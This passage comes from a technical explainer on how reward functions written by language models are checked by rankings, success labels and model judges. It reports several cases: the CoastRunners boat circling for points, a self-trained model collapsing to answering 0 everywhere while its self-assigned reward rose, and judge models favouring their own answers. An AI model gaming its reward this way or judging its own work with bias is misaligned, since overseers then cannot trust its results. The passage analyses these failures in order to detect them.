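The fifth step needs a measure of fit. Write G(a) for the return of rollout a. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to turn scores into probabilities of preference, gives the probability that the judge prefers a to b as

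P(a over b) = exp(βG(a)) / (exp(βG(a)) + exp(βG(b))).

The number β sets how closely the judge is assumed to follow the returns. At β = 0 the judge picks between rollouts at random, and at a high β it nearly always picks the one with the higher return. Zeng and colleagues use 0.9, which allows for some mistakes. Zeng and Xu had noticed that the model sometimes misranks rollouts that differ only in the third decimal place.

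Suppose the task is to open a drawer, and the reward gives w₁ points for each second the gripper spends at the handle and w₂ points for opening the drawer. In one rollout the robot touches the handle for five seconds and never pulls. In another it holds the handle for three seconds and pulls the drawer open. With both weights at 1, touching returns 5 and pulling returns 3 + 1 = 4. The language model prefers the pull, but under these returns the probability of that preference is only

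1 / (1 + exp(0.9 × (5 − 4))) = 0.29.

If w₂ rises to 4, the return for pulling becomes 7 and the probability rises to 0.86. The new weight fits the judge's preference about three times as well.

To find such weights, the method uses the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, which proposes a random change and compares how well the old and new weights explain all the preferences. In the textbook version with a symmetric proposal and no prior preference among weights, the algorithm always accepts better weights and sometimes accepts worse ones. For example, it would accept a return from w₂ = 4 to w₂ = 1 about a third of the time (0.29/0.86). Accepting some worse weights lets it explore the whole range of plausible weights. Zeng and Xu accept a change only if it reduces the inconsistency with the language model, so their procedure is a random hill-climbing search that ends with a single set of weights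 and no estimate of how uncertain they are.

That uncertainty can be large. In the drawer example, any w₂ above 2 puts the pull first, so 2.1 and 40 both match the judge's ranking, although training could go quite differently with each. The likelihood is always higher for the larger weight, because a wider gap between the rewards brings the probability closer to 1. Once the order is right, fitting therefore keeps increasing the weights unless something else limits them, and rewards of extreme scale cause problems in training.

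### What the judge sees, and what starts the update

The language model ranks rollouts by their last state only, while the return adds up rewards over the whole rollout. If two rollouts end with the drawer open, the model has no basis for ranking one above the other, even if the robot rammed the cabinet in one of them. The reward code may penalize ramming, but the rankings provide little evidence about how large the penalty should be.

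The judge can also misinterpret the task. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, the model treated "open" as yes-or-no and misranked drawers that were open to different degrees. Zeng and Xu's derivation assumes that the model's ranking matches the ranking of a person pursuing the true goal. But the same model also wrote the features, so it may repeat its own misreading when it ranks the rollouts.

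Sometimes the reward and the judge rank the rollouts in the same order, but the robot still fails. In Zeng and Xu's version, if the language model then finds no successful rollout, it identifies the obstacle and the reward or penalty term related to it, and the update strengthens that term. The 2024 version uses the true success rate to decide when the model should adjust the parameters. The threshold is 50 percent for agents trained with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, and 10 percent for agents trained with PPO. Ranking the rollouts requires no human help, but somebody has to write the test for success.

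Zeng and colleagues tested the method on nine tasks in two simulators and reported better and faster training. On PushChair, in which a robot pushes a chair to a target, they write that the success rate was 60.59 percent before the improvement and 83.65 percent after it. Their ablation table, which shows results with parts of the method removed, gives 0.69 and 0.84 instead, so the gain is either 23 points or 15. The same table is missing most of the entries for a cube task, so there is little evidence on whether the effect extends to other tasks.

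In a comparison with Eureka, the method used far fewer language-model tokens, the pieces of text for which providers charge. This is expected because Eureka has the model write 16 new programs per round, while this method mostly changes numbers in one program. Changing only the numbers also limits what the method can fix. If the code has no feature for how far the drawer is open, no choice of weights can make the reward prefer a wide opening to a narrow one.

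### The trajectory alignment coefficient

Researchers who only want to know how well a reward agrees with a judge can count the pairs. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned this count into a score, the trajectory alignment coefficient. It is an application of Kendall's tau-b, a long-established measure of agreement between rankings:

σ = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

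P is the number of pairs of rollouts that the reward and the judge put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only under the judge. The score runs from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

Here are four rollouts of the drawer task under an invented reward function.

| Rollout | Judge's rank | Return |
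|---|---:|---:|
| Drawer fully open | 1 | 9 |
| Drawer half open | 2 | 4 |
| Handle touched, drawer closed | 3 | 5 |
| Handle never reached | 4 | 1 |

Four rollouts make six pairs. The reward and the judge agree on five and disagree on one, the half-open drawer against the touched handle. There are no ties, so

σ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

If the rollout with the half-open drawer also had a return of 5, that pair would be a tie under the reward. P would still be 5, Q would be 0 and X would be 1, so the score would be 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91.

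Four rollouts are too few to conclude much. A reward that ordered them at random would score 0.67 or better one time in six. With ten rollouts and no ties, that chance falls to about 0.2 percent. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) compares rewards learned by five methods against the standard rewards of three simulated control tasks, and reports coefficients from −0.01 to 0.88, with a best value of 0.72 on the walking task.

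Unlike EPIC and STARC, the coefficient requires only preferences, not a correct reward function to compare against. Muslimani and colleagues also prove that potential-based shaping and multiplication by a positive number, neither of which changes the best policy, leave the coefficient unchanged if the rollouts go on indefinitely and start from the same distribution of states. The condition on starting states is necessary because shaping adds −Φ(s₀), the negative of the first state's potential, to the return. If one rollout starts with the robot at the handle and another starts with it across the room, shaping can reverse their order.

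The coefficient depends only on the order of the rollouts, so it can miss a flaw in the reward when outcomes depend on chance. In an example from Muslimani and colleagues, a safe trip returns 10, staying parked returns 0 and a crash returns −50. Any sensible judge would rank these three rollouts in the same order, so the coefficient is 1. But the reward favours driving whenever the risk of a crash is below one in six. A driver who crashes on one trip in ten has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, more than the 0 for staying parked, though most people would prefer the parked car. To detect this flaw, the judge has to compare policies or sets of rollouts, which the definition allows, instead of single trips.

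A reward can also be fitted directly to the coefficient. The count of agreements and disagreements gives no gradient to follow, because a small change in a weight usually doesn't change how the reward ranks any pair. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) replaces each agreement or disagreement with a smooth curve that levels off at 1 and −1. This also limits how much a judge's mistakes can affect the fit. Under the Bradley-Terry fit with β = 0.9, a pair that the reward gets wrong by 1 point adds 1.2 to the error, and a pair it gets wrong by 10 points adds 9. If the judge mislabelled the second pair, the fit will shift the weights substantially to reduce that error. With the smooth curve, no pair can add more than 2.

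They also prove that random labelling errors do not change which reward is best in the limit of a very steep curve, provided the judge is more likely to be right than wrong on every pair and some reward fits all the correct labels. A language model that treats "open" as yes-or-no does not meet these conditions, because it tends to make the same mistake on the same kind of pair.

### Filtering rewards before training in Gran Turismo

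Ma and colleagues at Sony use the coefficient to avoid training agents on bad reward functions. In each of four rounds, a language model writes ten reward functions for a racing agent. The system computes each function's coefficient on rollouts from earlier rounds and trains agents only on the best five. Scoring a function takes almost no computation compared with training an agent.

The preferences come from a vision-language model, which compares all ten pairs of the five new agents. It receives up to three minutes of each agent's race in 15-second clips, with ten video frames per second and the game's data on each car. The model describes the matching clips of two agents side by side. A language model then reads all the descriptions and must name the better agent, without the option of a tie. A Bradley-Terry ranking of the ten verdicts determines which reward function goes into the next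 round, and the verdicts are added to the preferences used for the filter.

To check the judge, the researchers asked ten people who knew the game to compare agents from ten of these rounds.

| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---:|
| Another person | 78.5% |
| Model with video and game data | 74.1% |
| Model with game data only | 71.5% |
| Model with video only | 63.0% |

The model agrees with people almost as often as they agree with each other, but agreement between people is not high. Without ties, an agreement rate p corresponds to a coefficient of 2p − 1, so the coefficient is about 0.57 between two people and about 0.48 between the model and people. The model also depends heavily on game data that records every car's position and speed, and many tasks have no comparable record. When the model judged from the videos alone, as people did, it did only 13 percentage points better than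 a coin toss.

The main experiment used a deliberately vague description, "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship", and compared the resulting agents with GT Sophy, Sony's superhuman racing agent, whose reward function experts had refined over a long time. Each agent started last in a field of 20. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time in contact with other cars or off the track than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

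| | Full system | One reward per round | No human comments | GT Sophy | Human expert |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Valid agents | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | – | – |
| Better average finish than GT Sophy | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | – | – |
| Best agent's average distance to the leader | 243 m | 269 m | 320 m | 318 m | 549 m |

The version with one reward per round has no filter and no choice among agents. Its results are worse, but it also trains one agent per round instead of five, so the difference may come from having fewer tries. Training five agents and picking one at random would isolate the value of the judge's preferences, but Ma and colleagues do not report that comparison.

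The version without human comments is more informative because it changes only the written feedback on the chosen agent, replacing a researcher's remarks with a language model's summary. The filter and the vision-language model's choice of agent stay the same, yet the number of valid agents falls from ten to three. The rewards also came to differ more in quality over the rounds. A ranking shows which of five agents is best, but not what is still wrong with it. The summary helped little with this because the language model was prompted to describe the driving neutrally, without judging whether it was good or bad.

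### How many preferences the filter needs

The researchers acknowledge that the filter probably contributed little to these results. There were no preferences for it to use in the first round, and 30 by the fourth. To find out how many it needs, they pooled all 400 preferences from the ten runs and drew samples of different sizes. For each pair of trained agents, they checked whether the reward with the higher coefficient had produced the agent that the model preferred. The predictions were clearly better than guessing only when the sample reached about 100 preferences.

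Sampling error explains much of this. If the preferences were independent, a coefficient near zero would have a standard error of about 0.3 with ten preferences and 0.1 with 100. Two rewards with true coefficients of 0.3 and 0.5 are hard to tell apart with only ten preferences. The test may even be too favourable, because the 400 pairs the group used to check the predictions include the pairs used to calculate the coefficients.

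More preferences would not help if all the rollouts showed the same kind of driving. The group found that some agents gained places by taking illegal shortcuts. If none of the recorded agents had done this, a reward with no penalty for leaving the track could have had a coefficient of 1, and the next agent, trained on that reward, could have learned to cut corners. Muslimani and colleagues get more variety by recording agents they trained on different reward functions.

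Ma and colleagues also tested how the generated rewards differ from one another. They took the best generated function as a reference and adjusted only the weights of the others to match it on a varied set of rollouts. The average correlation rose to nearly 1, so the functions had much the same components and differed mostly in their weights. This supports Zeng and colleagues' decision to keep the features fixed and fit the weights, at least for this task. When Ma and colleagues trained new agents on two poor functions with adjusted weights, one agent improved clearly. The other finished higher but collided more often, even though its adjusted reward correlated almost perfectly with the reference.

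Similarity to GT Sophy's expert-written reward was a poor guide to quality. Its correlation with an agent's finishing position was −0.18, meaning that more similar rewards led to only slightly better places.

### Letting success labels do the judging

If the environment records which rollouts succeeded, no model has to compare them. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called CARD that uses these records. CARD trains an agent on the first reward function and keeps its rollouts. After each revision, it checks whether the new function scores the successful rollouts above the failed ones. A strict test would require the worst success to outscore the best failure, but in practice the function passes if at least 80 percent of the comparisons are correct. CARD then trains an agent on it. If the function fails,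 CARD skips the training and sends the language model the share of correct comparisons and details of two rollouts, so that it can try again.

CARD compares the average reward per step instead of the return. In many robot tasks the episode ends when the robot succeeds, so a failed rollout is longer and has more steps on which to collect reward. Averaging makes the check fairer, but it can also hide a fault in the reward function. Suppose a robot opens a drawer in 50 steps in one rollout, with a reward of 1.2 per step, and hovers at the handle for 200 steps in another, with 0.8 per step. The success has the higher average, so the function passes. But the failure has the higher return, at 160 against 60 without discounting and 69 against 47 with a discount factor of 0.99, so an agent that maximises return will learn to hover.

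The researchers say that the check needs no ground-truth reward, which is true in the sense that nobody writes a dense one. The check still uses a success label, which is a success metric, and a reward function can satisfy it by rewarding success directly. On a task in which a robot unlocks a door, the revised function failed the check, and the language model responded by adding a large reward for completing the task, in effect putting the label into the reward function. Success then rose considerably.

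On 12 simulated manipulation tasks, Sun and colleagues report that CARD matched or beat expert-written rewards on ten and clearly beat them on three. CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task, against 663,000 for Eureka, mostly because it made three calls to the language model instead of 96. In an ablation on three tasks, performance fell when they removed either the feedback from the ranking check or one of the two kinds of training feedback. With only two revisions, the check can skip few training runs, so it would save more of them in a longer search. But a third revision made the reward considerably worse on two tasks.

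### One expert rollout and ten thousand noisy copies

*PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) is for cases where nobody can run the environment. It starts with a large set of recorded rollouts of unknown quality and one rollout by an expert. It assumes that a good reward function should score the expert's rollout at least as high as any other in the set, and higher than noisy copies of itself. *PROF* makes 10,000 such copies by adding noise to the recorded observations and actions, with a standard deviation of 5 percent of each quantity's normal variation. It leaves the last step unchanged because that step often shows whether the task succeeded.

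The dominance score of a reward function is the average of two shares:

S = ½ × (share of recorded rollouts at or below λ + share of noisy copies below λ).

The threshold λ is the expert's return with a 1 percent tolerance in the expert's favour. If 90 percent of the recorded rollouts and 70 percent of the copies fall below it, the score is 0.8. The language model then compares the highest- and lowest-scoring functions, explains the difference and writes improved versions.

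Because of the tolerance, a function that returns 1 at every step can get a perfect score of 1. It gives the expert and all the noisy copies the same return, say 1,000 for 1,000 steps. The threshold is then 1,010, so every copy counts as worse than the expert. So does every recorded rollout, as long as none is much longer than the expert's. A large constant bonus for staying upright, which is common in walking tasks, could inflate the score of an otherwise sensible function in the same way. The constant function is easy to detect because its rewards have a standard deviation of zero, which is a good reason to look at the reward statistics first.

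The noisy copies are also not real behaviour, because when noise shifts a robot's recorded position, the rest of the rollout does not change as it would in the simulator. The copies test how the code responds to small errors in the recorded data, not what happens when a robot moves slightly differently.

Even so, the rewards worked well when Sun and colleagues used them to label existing data sets and trained agents on the labelled data. Over nine data sets of simulated running and hopping, the agents' scores totalled 724.8. The best competing method, which rewards steps that resemble the expert's, reached 713.3, and agents trained on the original rewards reached 692.4. On six data sets in which a four-legged robot navigates a maze, the totals were 409.4, 400.8 and 378.0, in the same order. The method still relied on the original rewards, because the researchers chose the rollout with the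 highest original return as the expert.

Agents did best after one round of revision on the running tasks and after two in the mazes, and further rounds lowered their scores. *PROF* always keeps the function with the highest dominance score so far, so the later functions did at least as well on the ranking check as the earlier ones, but they trained worse agents. The researchers suggest that the extra rounds had no new information to use and may have introduced reward hacking.

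## When the model that wrote the reward also judges it

In self-alignment, the judge is usually the language model that wrote the reward. The model therefore interprets the task both when it writes the code and when it decides which behaviour is better. Its verdicts can expose mistakes in the code if its interpretation is correct, but a misinterpretation will tend to carry over into the verdicts, so the code will pass.

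### Closing one gap and leaving the other

Baek and colleagues say self-alignment aims to produce a reward function that gives trainable signals, "reflecting the intend of LLM". Taken literally, this means the reward function should match what the model meant rather than what the story's author wanted.

Suppose a model takes "the player must encounter a bat" to mean only that the level must contain a bat. It also mixes up the tile numbers, so its code rewards scorpions. The model then compares three finished levels with its own idea of the story, notices the wrong tile number and corrects it.

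| Level | Person's verdict | Model's verdict | Reward before correction | Reward after correction |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Bat beside the path | Good | Good | 0 | 1 |
| Bat walled off in a corner | Bad | Good | 0 | 1 |
| Scorpion beside the path, no bat | Bad | Bad | 1 | 0 |

The correction improves the code, which now matches the model's judgement on all three levels instead of none, and the person's on two instead of one. But the code now rewards the walled-off bat, and more rounds of self-alignment would not fix this error because the code already matches the model's judgement.

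Zeng and colleagues deal with this problem by assuming that the model's "intrinsic understanding of tasks" makes its rankings match a person's. Their algorithm treats those rankings as the ground truth.

Fitting reward weights to a model's comparisons allows for mistakes, but only random ones. If a judge is right 70 percent of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of 11 verdicts is right 92 percent of the time. But a model that treats "open" as yes-or-no rather than a matter of degree, as one did with drawers, gives the same wrong answer all 11 times. More comparisons then make the fitted weights more certain without correcting the error.

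The judge's information also comes from the reward code, because the system describes each rollout by listing the names and values of its features. Even a judge that understood the task perfectly could miss a collision if the reward function has no feature for it.

### How much a shared misreading weakens the check

The table uses invented rates to compare how two judges would handle 1,000 reward functions. The model that writes the functions misreads 20 percent of tasks, and a function is wrong exactly when the model misread its task. Both judges pass 95 percent of the correct functions. The first judge passes 20 percent of the wrong ones, and the second, which shares the writer's misreadings, passes 90 percent of them.

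| | Judge with separate errors | Judge that shares the misreading |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct functions passed | 760 of 800 | 760 of 800 |
| Wrong functions passed | 40 of 200 | 180 of 200 |
| Share of passed functions that are wrong | 5% | 19% |
| Share of rejected functions that are wrong | 80% | 33% |

The first judge cuts the share of wrong functions from 20 to 5 percent, while the second cuts it only to 19 percent. Two thirds of the functions that the second judge rejects are correct. It also passes more functions overall, 94 percent compared with 80 percent, so a high rate of agreement between code and judge doesn't by itself show that the functions are correct.

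The general rule is

odds of wrong after passing = odds of wrong before × (pass rate of wrong functions / pass rate of correct functions).

Here the odds that a function is wrong start at 1 to 4. If the judge passes wrong and correct functions equally often, a pass leaves those odds unchanged. A judge that shares half of the misreadings of the model that wrote the reward would pass 55 percent of the wrong functions, and 13 percent of the functions it passed would be wrong.

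Adding more judges helps only if their errors differ. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that in AI code review, two reviewers with the same blind spots miss about as much together as either does alone. If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of faults, together they would miss 4 percent if their errors were independent, but still 20 percent if their blind spots were identical.

Repeated revision can weaken even the better judge. Suppose the model revises each rejected function without correcting its misreading, and the judge evaluates each revision independently. A judge that passes 20 percent of wrong functions will pass 67 percent of them within five attempts. Nearly all correct functions will also pass, so 14 percent of the accepted functions will be wrong instead of 5 percent.

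### Letting the model score its own levels

Baek and colleagues tested using the model, instead of the program, to produce the scores that guide tree and graph prompting. For each story, the model received ten generated levels and gave a score between 0 and 1.

| Scorer guiding the search | Prompting | Before feedback | After feedback | Change |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Human-written program | Tree | 0.001 | 0.163 | +0.162 |
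| Human-written program | Graph | 0.053 | 0.142 | +0.090 |
| Language model | Tree | 0.261 | 0.050 | −0.211 |
| Language model | Graph | 0.125 | 0.069 | −0.056 |

Feedback improved the results when the program guided the search and worsened them when the model did. The group concludes that the model's inaccurate scores often led the search in the wrong direction.

The size of the contrast is misleading, though. The scorer only affects which functions the model revises, so it can't have influenced the scores before feedback, yet these already differed under tree prompting (0.001 and 0.261). The model-guided runs may have started with better functions by chance, in which case some decline was likely anyway. Or the model may also have produced the reported scores for its own runs, which would put the two halves of the table on different scales. The paper does not make clear whether it did.

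If the program scored everything, the final results are a fairer comparison. With the model as scorer, they were 0.113 lower under tree prompting and 0.073 lower under graph prompting. The table gives no measure of spread, but the group's other feedback-only results have standard deviations of about 0.2. With 20 runs per average, the standard error of a difference would be around 0.06, so these gaps are suggestive but not conclusive.

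The experiment also doesn't show why the model scored badly. It may have misunderstood the stories, or it may have understood them and failed to trace a path through a grid of numbers. Baek and colleagues attribute this to a lack of objectivity and consistency, and suggest giving the model examples to compare or asking it several times. Asking several times would help with inconsistent scoring, but not if the model makes the same mistake each time, such as accepting a walled-off bat.

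### A judge that invents its own metrics

Cardenoso and Caarls go further with LEARN-Opt, a system in which language models generate the success metrics used to select the rewards. The system takes a plain-language description of the environment and the task as input.

1. A model writes eight reward functions, and an agent trains on each.
2. A second model call, the planner, works out what good behaviour would look like and proposes a metric.
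3. A third call, the coder, turns the metric into a program that scores the recorded behaviour, and writes another program that ranks the agents by their scores. The two programs together form an analyzer.
4. The planner and coder repeat this until there are three analyzers, which then vote on the best reward function.
5. The model writes eight variations of the winner. The same three analyzers judge every later round, for five rounds of optimization.

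In the main experiments, all of these calls go to the same small model, GPT-4.1-nano. If it misreads the task, the error can affect both the reward functions and the metrics. The vote protects against an odd metric from one analyzer, but not against a misreading that all three share. The planner and coder also run at a low temperature of 0.2, which probably makes the analyzers more alike.

Cardenoso and Caarls evaluated the selected rewards with metrics they had written themselves. Eureka used these metrics during its search, while LEARN-Opt did not have access to them. Each system ran ten times per task. The table gives the best and the average run, tested on four random seeds that the search had not used.

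| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka, best / average | LEARN-Opt, best / average | LEARN-Opt with human metrics, best / average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Balancing a pole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52 / 5.02 | 3.40 / 5.59 | 3.38 / 6.88 |
| Hovering: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34 / 0.54 | 0.39 / 0.75 | 0.37 / 0.46 |
| Four-legged runner: forward speed | 7.04 | 7.82 / 5.55 | 8.07 / 5.30 | 7.49 / 7.01 |
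| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 5.90 / 3.99 | 5.42 / 4.46 | 5.14 / 4.53 |
| Cabinet: share of steps with the door open | 0.36 | 0.26 / 0.07 | 0.52 / 0.15 | 0.54 / 0.16 |

LEARN-Opt's best run beat Eureka's on three of the five tasks, and its average run beat Eureka's on two, which is a good result for a system without a human-written metric. But every system's average run did worse than the simulator's original reward on every task, and the researchers used their own metrics to pick the best runs. They also used those metrics to choose the number of analyzers, by checking on three of the five tasks how often the analyzers' vote matched the human-metric choice.

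The last column is the most direct test of the invented metrics, because only the source of the metrics changes. Human metrics improved the average run substantially in hovering and four-legged running, and slightly on the humanoid and cabinet tasks. They also made the results more consistent. For the four-legged runner, the standard deviation across runs fell from 2.50 to 0.41. On the pole task, however, human metrics gave worse results.

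Several differences between the methods confound the comparison with Eureka. Eureka reads source code instead of a description, and Cardenoso and Caarls attribute its failure on the cabinet task to a mismatch between the code it received and the objective.

The tasks were also hard to misread. "Make the ant run forward as fast as possible" almost spells out the metric, forward speed. A vague task, like the one about sportsmanship in Gran Turismo, would be a harder test of whether a model can work out what to measure.

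### When samples agree

The *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process*, or URDP, uses agreement as a sign of reliability before any training. The language model writes several reward functions, and the system checks how often each component appears among them, counting near-identical components as the same. The uncertainty of a component is

U = 1 − (number of samples that contain it / total number of samples).

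For example, nine of ten dungeon rewards might include a term for a bat anywhere in the level, while only one includes a term for a bat near the path. The first term then has an uncertainty of 0.1 and the second has an uncertainty of 0.9, even though the second fits the story. Agreement shows what the model tends to write, so it is a good guide to the task only if the model tends to interpret the task correctly.

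URDP's results show that rare components can be valuable. Those with an uncertainty above 0.9 were often ones that human designers had not used, and agents did worse when the researchers removed them. The paper therefore proposes running more simulations for uncertain functions, but its pseudo-code divides the number of simulations by the uncertainty, which would give those functions fewer.

URDP uses agreement to skip redundant candidates and to guide the tuning of weights, but it chooses the final reward by training agents and measuring them with the benchmarks' success metrics. It needed about 52 percent as many training runs as Eureka to reach its best results. This supports using agreement to save computation, but it doesn't support replacing a success metric with agreement.

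### When agreement becomes the reward

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a language model on mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers, using only agreement among its own answers as the reward. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and the most common final answer became the label. Each solution got a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the label and 0 if it didn't.

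On two of three training sets, the model that assigned its own reward did about as well on separate test problems as one trained on the correct answers. On the third, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, it improved at a similar rate until roughly 400 to 600 training steps. Then its accuracy collapsed while the reward it gave itself jumped. It had learned to give nearly the same final answer to every problem.

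*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from another model. The model was asked how to make a sugar solution and correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It gave the same answer to a physics problem about a wheel. Because all its attempts agreed on 0, each received the full reward.

If the model's most likely answer to a problem is wrong, majority voting usually rewards that answer, making it even more likely. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that under such a reward the probability of the most likely answer converges to 1, whether or not the answer is correct.

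Reward-writing systems revise the reward code until it matches the language model's judgments. If agreement is the only goal, the process doesn't favour a correct reading over an incorrect one. The systems usually leave the model's weights unchanged, so the model itself doesn't learn to give the same verdict on everything.

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. First, they stopped training when accuracy peaked on a small set of problems with known answers, and one percent of the hard training set was enough to find this point. Second, they took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed, which made training stable and worked about as well. Third, they trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which delayed the collapse. Fixed labels stop the standard from drifting, but they preserve any errors it started with. Much the same is true when a language model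 with frozen weights judges rewards.

Rephrasing the questions can also help. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of plain majority voting fell sharply during training, while a method that also used rephrased questions stayed stable. For reward design, this suggests describing the task in several ways and checking whether the model still prefers the same rollouts. This check could reveal a misreading that depends on the wording, but not one that occurs with every paraphrase.

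*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) aims to explain when majority-vote rewards can replace verification, and says the question of when training without labels works is unsettled.

### The case for using a model as judge

The shared-misreading argument matters less if misreadings are rare, as they may be on simple robot tasks. The rewards from Zeng and colleagues' system performed nearly as well as expert-written ones on most of their six main tasks. On the chair-pushing task, their system reached more than double the expert reward's peak success rate of 35.34 percent. The simulator measured success, so these results do not depend on the model's own evaluation.

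Human-written rewards are not always better in the dungeon either. In Baek and colleagues' tests, they scored 0.007 and 0.033 on two stories in which a door must separate the player from a treasure, while the full system with graph prompting scored 0.873 and 0.467. On the bat story, the human-written reward scored 1.000 and the system scored 0.071. These scores combine the effects of reading, coding and training, but they show that a person's reward code does not reliably capture what people want.

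Another argument is that judging behavior is easier than writing a reward for it. Zeng and colleagues saw a robot learn to hold a cabinet handle without pulling it, until the model's rankings led to a higher weight on pulling. The model had judged the behavior correctly even though its reward code was wrong, and self-alignment can fix this kind of error.

Judging can be hard, however. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) tested coding agents on requests from real software projects. The agents completed 95 percent of the requests when given one at a time. But when models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, were asked whether a finished implementation was correct, they were right only 53 percent of the time. With accuracy that close to chance, a pass would barely change the odds in the calculation above.

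Reading code for faults is probably harder than comparing two robots' behaviour. In Gran Turismo, the vision-language model agreed with people almost as often as people agreed with each other. This is a reason to show the judge what the agent did instead of asking it whether the reward code looks right.

Cuadron and Gupta also found that a small amount of outside information helps. In a series of 20 requests, each building on the last, agents finished with fully working code 51 percent of the time. When they learned from hidden tests that a request had failed, but not what was wrong, and had one chance to repair it, the figure rose to 59 percent.

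### A fresh context or a different model

A judge that hasn't seen the reward code may be less likely to repeat the errors in it. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs written by language models and had models write tests for them. Tests written after the faulty code caught about 14 percent of the faults, and tests written independently caught 25 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step made no apparent difference.

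That is a useful gain, but three quarters of the faults still went undetected. If the same rates applied to the 1,000 reward functions above, 18 percent of the accepted functions would be wrong when the model could see the code and 16 percent when it couldn't. The comparison is rough, and it may be too pessimistic because the researchers deliberately kept faults that were hard to detect.

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) argues that separating the two roles helps only if the second agent does not inherit the first one's interpretation, for example by reading its code or explanations. By that standard, the systems above separate the roles poorly. Baek and colleagues show the model its previous reward code when asking it to comment on the levels, and Zeng and colleagues describe rollouts using the reward's own features. A more independent judge would see the person's original wording and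 a full record of the behaviour, but not the code. *Who Verifies the Builder?* also notes that two copies of one model may still share errors from their training, and treats it as an open empirical question whether a separate context is enough.

Using a different model as the judge also avoids a more direct bias, a model's tendency to favor its own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 clinical questions and rank all the answers. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. All eight models showed this bias, even though the researchers hid who had written each answer. It also persisted without a scoring rubric, so the rubric did not cause it.

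That result may not carry over fully to reward design. A model comparing robot rollouts is not judging its own prose, so a preference for a familiar style is less likely to affect its choice. The result is more relevant when the model reviews its own reward code or decides whether its own explanation of a failure makes sense.

Some evidence suggests that using a different model as the judge helps. Cardenoso and Caarls tried six models alone and one mixture, in which GPT-4.1-nano wrote the rewards and the larger GPT-4.1-mini evaluated them. Only the mixture found a reward that beat the original on the humanoid task. This was one success on one task. The two models are also closely related, so the larger model's ability may matter more than its independence.

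*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that faults tend to cluster within particular models, which supports using a different model as judge. But on one problem, 34 partly correct programs from several models failed in 16 different patterns, and most of the failures had the same underlying cause. Models can likewise give different verdicts on individual rollouts while sharing a misunderstanding of the task. Using a model from another provider may not solve this either, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that function similarly to themselves.

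## How these checks bear on specification gaming and reward misspecification

*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming that a high score would mean a good race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

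People chose this reward, but a language model could easily have written the same one, and the same checks apply.

### What each check would have shown

The scoring code works, so it passes an execution check. The reward statistics would probably look normal too. A boat acting at random hits a target now and then, but it has almost no chance of repeatedly circling the lagoon with the right timing, so random play doesn't reveal the problem.

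A probe run is more promising, though the return alone would mislead because it rises as the agent gets better at circling. The researchers would also need to record whether the boat finishes. High reward with almost no finishes triggers the reward-hacking warning in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. But if the probe ended before the agent found the lagoon, the boat would be hitting targets along the course without yet having finished a race, and a good learner would look the same at that stage.

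Ranking rollouts reveals the circling only if one of the rollouts shows it. Suppose a fast finish scores 100 points, a slow finish 80 and half a lap of the course 40. A judge who cares about the race ranks them in the same order, so the trajectory alignment coefficient is 1. If a fourth rollout shows a boat circling for 120 points, the reward ranks it first and the judge ranks it last. Three of the six pairs are then in the wrong order, and the coefficient drops to 0.

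The language model acting as judge also has to use the correct goal for the race. If it judged the boats by points scored, it would rank the circling boat first.

DeepMind (2020) traces the fault to reward shaping. The points for targets were meant to guide the boat round the course, but they were not potential-based, so they changed which policy was best. Potential-based rewards sum to zero over a closed loop if discounting is ignored, so a programmer can quickly test for this fault without training an agent, by driving the boat round a few loops and adding up the points. A positive total does not prove there is a fault, since some tasks consist of repeating an action, but it shows where an agent could collect reward forever.

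### Wrong weights, wrong concepts and wrong scope

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studies such faults systematically. The researchers wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. Each faulty reward is a proxy for a true reward, which they measured but never used in training. The last column of the table gives the number of proxies that led to low true reward.

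| Error | Example from traffic control | A similar error in the dungeon | Harmful proxies |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Wrong weights: the right quantities with the wrong importance | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Too small a penalty for surplus monsters | 1 of 4 |
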